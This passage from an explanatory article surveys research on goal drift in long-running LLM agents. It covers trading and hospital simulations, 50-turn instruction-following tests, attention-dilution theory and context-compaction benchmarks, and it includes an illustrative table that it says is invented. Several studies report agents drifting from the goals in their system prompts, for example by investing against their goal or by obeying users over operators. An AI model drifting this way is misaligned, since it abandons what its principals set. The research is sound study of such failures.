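- Reminder: a copy of the original budget appears just before the decision.
- Neutral history: unrelated text with the same number of tokens replaces everything between the user's original message and the decision.

The table gives invented results for four agents, each with a single cause of drift. Each figure is the share of decisions in which the agent buys the $600 lens. All three edits are at step 500.

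| Cause | Step 20, unedited | Step 500, unedited | Changed budget | Reminder | Neutral history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost influence | 4% | 60% | 61% | 6% | 58% |
| Competition | 4% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| Removal | 4% | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Weak compliance | 55% | 60% | 72% | 52% | 56% |

A researcher can identify the agent with weak compliance at step 20, before it has had time to drift. Changing the budget has a large effect on the agent with competing material, so the original message still affects its behaviour at step 500, and taking the competing material away restores good behaviour. Neutral text harms the agent with lost influence as much as the real log does, which suggests that distance is the cause. Changing the budget gives the same result for removal as for lost influence, but the agent with removal recovers once the original message is back in the context. A researcher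 can also detect removal by searching the context for the budget.

Detecting a difference as large as the 30-point rise from 60% to 90% takes only about 30 decisions per version. Even then, the results can mislead. If later messages pushed the agent to buy the expensive lens 99% of the time, raising the budget could hardly increase that figure, and the budget would seem to have no influence. A reminder adds emphasis as well as reducing distance, so a fair control is a reminder of something irrelevant in the same place. The neutral text has to be something the model can process normally, or it will itself disturb the model's behaviour.

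### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) carried out parts of this test in *Technical Report*. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with one step per quarter. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

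The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent away from its goal:

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If the share falls from 80% in the baseline run to 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline largely removes weak compliance from the score. Because the score cannot fall below zero, chance differences between runs can raise the average but never lower it, which biases it slightly upward. If φ had a standard deviation of 0.1 across identical runs, an agent with no drift would score about 0.06 on average.

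In one experiment, the agents worked for 30 steps while they received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly told them to change goals. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted most from the profit goal.

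Arike and colleagues then added sentences to the system prompt saying that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Drift fell significantly in every case, and little remained. The system prompt was equally far back in both versions, yet its wording made a large difference throughout the run, so its influence can't have disappeared. Competition between the two goals explains the drift better, since an agent with the shorter prompt could reasonably think that a fund manager should consider its investors' concerns.

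In a harder experiment, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the next ten steps. They used the stronger prompt throughout. Drift grew with the length of the first phase in all four models, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without contrary messages.

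Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. In 240 of these runs, it never scored above zero for how it invested its money, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few high-emission stocks it should have sold. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks when there were no contrary messages, but sold fewer of the wrong ones as the first phase got longer, which a researcher looking only at purchases would have missed.

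### Distance or imitation

To test whether distance caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, and rose only slightly as the message got longer. The one exception was Haiku's failure to sell. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain most of the drift in these models, at least up to the 32 steps this version covered.

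Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. An agent that imitated these strings would stop calling its tools and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

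Neither replacement closely resembles a real log. A model may ignore thousands of copies of one token more easily than thousands of tokens of price lists, which would hide the effect of distance. The random strings test whether a model copies nonsense, but in the original runs the model had a long record of competent trading for a different purpose. Unrelated but coherent text would be a better neutral history.

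A third experiment swapped the histories of two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Sonnet made some investments that didn't fit its goal when it continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase, which it had never done after its own. Most of the differences were not significant, but they suggested an experiment that later researchers ran on stronger models.

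### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025 and found that contrary messages alone no longer had much effect. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal and had each of the other models continue it for ten steps.

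Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further after taking over. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited run also included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

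Part of this drift comes from how the score works. Menon and colleagues measured the fund's holdings at each step:

$$\text{drift}_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{\text{money in right stocks}-\text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total money}}$$

An agent that inherits $10 million in the wrong stocks and invests $5 million of new money in the right ones scores 0.67, although every purchase it made was correct. Most models did something close to this in the runs with a change of goal. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. Counting this as drift is fair, because the system prompt required them to use the whole budget, including money already invested, but it is a much milder failure than adopting the wrong goal. In the version without a change of goal, all the models continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may depend on details of that run.

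The researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps in the experiment that corresponds to the changed-budget version of the test. Only Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept to the old goal. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet reliably adopted the new goal, so that goal was close enough for it to use. When Sonnet didn't reason first, the record of its earlier trades seems to have outweighed the new goal.

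How well a model keeps to its system prompt in a short test with a single conflict is a poor guide to whether it will drift over a long run. Menon and colleagues ran such a test by following the system prompt directly with a user message that gave the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B had the next-best result, although it drifted easily in the other experiments. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user.

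The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while staff messages and patient deaths pushed them towards treating the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift much better than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They also note that a model's own values could matter. Many people would consider drift towards treating the sickest first an improvement.

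### Instructions over 50 turns

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar problem in chatbots, which followed their system prompt less well after a few rounds of conversation. According to Xiang, the researchers attributed this to declining attention to the prompt and proposed a change to the attention calculation to counter it.

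In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured the decline over much longer conversations. They collected 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or making every answer snarky, and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns. Another model judged whether each reply met all the constraints in force at that point. They tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

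| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three constraints at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of time, because the number of constraints each turn must meet also grows during the conversation. A model that met each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 80% of turns with one constraint and 51% with three. The figure for three constraints from the start doesn't have this problem.

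The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the decline. In a check on replies with known answers, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of those that met their constraint, but it would have to make this mistake more often at later turns to cause the decline.

Part of the drop in accuracy could be due to constraints being removed from the context. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent part, so a constraint from turn 1 might have been missing by turn 50. In another set of conversations, the user added and replaced constraints at random, and every active constraint was at most 15 turns old. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, so removal can't be the whole explanation.

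In some conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1, even late in the conversation, so the models could still follow a new instruction at turn 41. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn. One possible reason is that the many earlier replies that followed older constraints competed with the new one. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could by replacing the older replies with neutral ones.

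### Whether drift levels off

A decline over 50 turns needn't continue for 500. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift can settle at a stable level. They treat it as a balance between forces that push the model away from its goal and forces that pull it back. In its simplest form, the idea is

$$D_{t+1}=(1-k)\,D_t+b$$

where D is the amount of drift, b is the push away from the goal at each turn, and k is the fraction of existing drift that the model corrects. Drift stops growing when the two balance, at $D=b/k$. A reminder lowers D for a while, and regular reminders keep the average lower.

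With b = 0.02 and k = 0.1, drift settles at 0.2 and gets halfway there in about seven turns. With b = 0.002 and k = 0.01, it settles at the same level but takes about 69 turns to get halfway. In the second case, a 50-turn test would show a steady decline with no sign of levelling off. SEQUOR's results are therefore compatible with a stable level, and testing whether one exists would require longer conversations.

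An agent may also stabilise at a bad level, such as exceeding its budget in 30% of purchases. And the equation allows only one stable level, whereas Menon and colleagues found that after they rewrote the system prompt, models almost always pursued either the old goal or the new one rather than a mixture. In such cases, the history may determine which of two stable patterns the agent falls into. A reminder could then have a lasting effect only if it were large enough to move the agent from one pattern to the other.

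### What the no-hair theorem proves

The strongest theoretical claim about forgetting a goal is Xiang's "conditional no-hair theorem". The name comes from a result in physics that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. The theorem concerns two different prompts followed by the same text, so it limits only the direct effect of a prompt.

The proof starts from the way attention divides its weight. Suppose a prompt of P tokens has t tokens after it, and every attention score lies between −B and B. One token can then receive at most $e^{2B}$ times the weight of another, so the whole prompt's share of the attention is at most

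$$\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

In the first layer, this shrinking share is the only way the prompt can affect later activations. In deeper layers, a token can also pick up traces of the prompt from the tokens in between. Those traces themselves fade roughly in proportion to 1/j at a distance of j tokens, and averaging 1/j over t tokens gives about (ln t)/t. Each layer after the first therefore adds at most one logarithmic factor. For a model with L layers, the difference between the final activations after the two prompts is at most

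$$C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where C depends on the model but not on the length of the text. The logarithm grows so slowly that the difference eventually shrinks almost as fast as 1/t. Xiang also solved a simplified model with completely uniform attention, in which the logarithmic factors really do appear, so no better proof can remove them in general.

The theorem applies to transformers with ordinary attention over the whole context. It requires that activations not be too close to zero before they are rescaled, since rescaling a tiny activation could magnify a tiny difference. Xiang checked this condition on test texts but didn't prove that it always holds. The theorem doesn't cover recurrent layers, layers that attend only to recent text, or designs that increase attention scores as the context grows, so it doesn't apply to many current hybrid models.

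Even where the theorem applies, an agent may still remember its budget after 200,000 tokens. In the early layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the highest and lowest attention scores typically differed by 17 or 18 after training. A difference of 17 gives the higher-scoring token 24 million times the weight of the other. A single budget token with the top score could therefore receive 99% of the attention even among 200,000 other tokens, which is why models can still find a fact in a very long text.

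The theorem also limits how much the next token's probabilities can differ between the two prompts, given the same text so far. But it applies to one token at a time, and the limits for all later tokens add up to infinity, so it doesn't rule out a goal that has a tiny direct effect on each of thousands of decisions and a large effect overall.

### More attention to an instruction

Xiang also tested whether increasing a model's attention to an instruction makes the model follow it better. The instruction was a system prompt to answer only in French, and the models were two small chat versions of Qwen2.5. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote 2,048 tokens, 31% of its outputs were entirely in French. Raising the prompt's attention scores increased this to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

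These large improvements show that the instruction was still available to the smaller model when it stopped following it. They are weaker evidence that dilution was the cause, because in the larger model a constant increase worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text, and only the growing one offsets a shrinking share of attention. Results were less clear in eight-turn conversations where the user wrote in English. Without the change, 78% of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 84–91% with it, and this difference could be due to chance.

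A drawback of the extra attention was that the larger model more often ended up writing about the instruction itself. This happened in 56% to 69% of the single long outputs, up from 19%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. An agent with too much attention on its budget might similarly discuss the budget at every step.

### Compaction as a limit on direct reach

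After compaction replaces earlier steps with a summary, those steps can affect the agent only indirectly, through the summary or through things the agent changed, such as files and orders. If each compaction had a 95% chance of preserving a spending limit, and the agent never recovered a lost limit, the limit would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction harms an agent's work. They used 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. On average, the agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks. With the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, it completed 68.5%.

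Some of this loss may have other causes. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, and an agent with its full history might sometimes exceed that limit too. Selecting tasks with three successes also picks some that the agent solved partly by luck. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all the summaries were tested under the same conditions.

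When compaction came three quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, success fell from 53% to 35% in web research but rose from 64% to 86% in programming. A programming agent's earlier work remains in its files. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the agent with no history or summary three quarters of the way through. It succeeded in 72% of cases if it kept the changed files and in 16% if it had to restart from the original files. Steps the agent could no longer read therefore still had a strong relayed effect through the files.

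The benchmark doesn't test whether a goal survives compaction, because it keeps the system prompt and task instruction in the context word for word. Some summaries still misstated the goal or its constraints. Among failed runs, those with such errors were about 10 percentage points more likely to include an action or conclusion that the agent hadn't verified. An inaccurate summary can therefore conflict with the original instruction even when that instruction stays in the context. A limit that the user sets later, for example at step 200, can also be lost unless the software adds it to the text it preserves.

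### What a summary does to the next action

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared next actions, as the four-cause test does. Their agent operated simulated apps, and its software repeatedly updated a summary of the run. At each decision they sampled 24 next actions with the full history and 24 with each of three shortened histories, then measured how much the choices differed, using total variation corrected for noise.

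| What the agent had besides the older summary | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Recent steps, word for word | 0.149 |
| Recent steps, merged into the summary | 0.233 |
| No recent steps | 0.289 |

Merging the recent steps into the summary thus preserved roughly 40% of the benefit of having them word for word. The figure is rough because differences of this kind don't simply add up. It also covers recent steps in general, and a summary might preserve a budget much better than it preserves the details of the last few tool calls.

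Deleting the oldest steps worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better, except when the context was very short. With the shortest contexts, the agent succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with summarising and 42.2% with deletion. But this agent could look up most old information again in the apps. The purchasing agent has no way to recover a budget that its user mentioned once, so deletion would be a poor choice for it unless the software kept the user's message.

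Summaries also made the agent worse at stopping. At points where the run was about to end, the agent stopped in 67% of samples with its full history, 45% with a very short summary, and 77% with the same amount of recent text as the summary, kept word for word. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent loses track of where it is in the task, even when the summary contains the relevant facts. A purchasing agent could therefore order the same microscope twice and exceed its budget, even if the summary stated the budget correctly.

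### Failures before the context is full

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. All the models had some runs that went badly wrong, but these failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up. If removal were the main cause of drift, agents would tend to fail soon after that point.

This result doesn't identify the cause, because weak compliance or competition from the agent's own earlier mistakes could produce failures at any point. It does show why the number of steps in a task should be considered separately from the size of the context window, a distinction that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also makes. A purchasing agent can stop following its budget with plenty of room left in its context, so a developer should run the test at several points, starting well before the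 first compaction.
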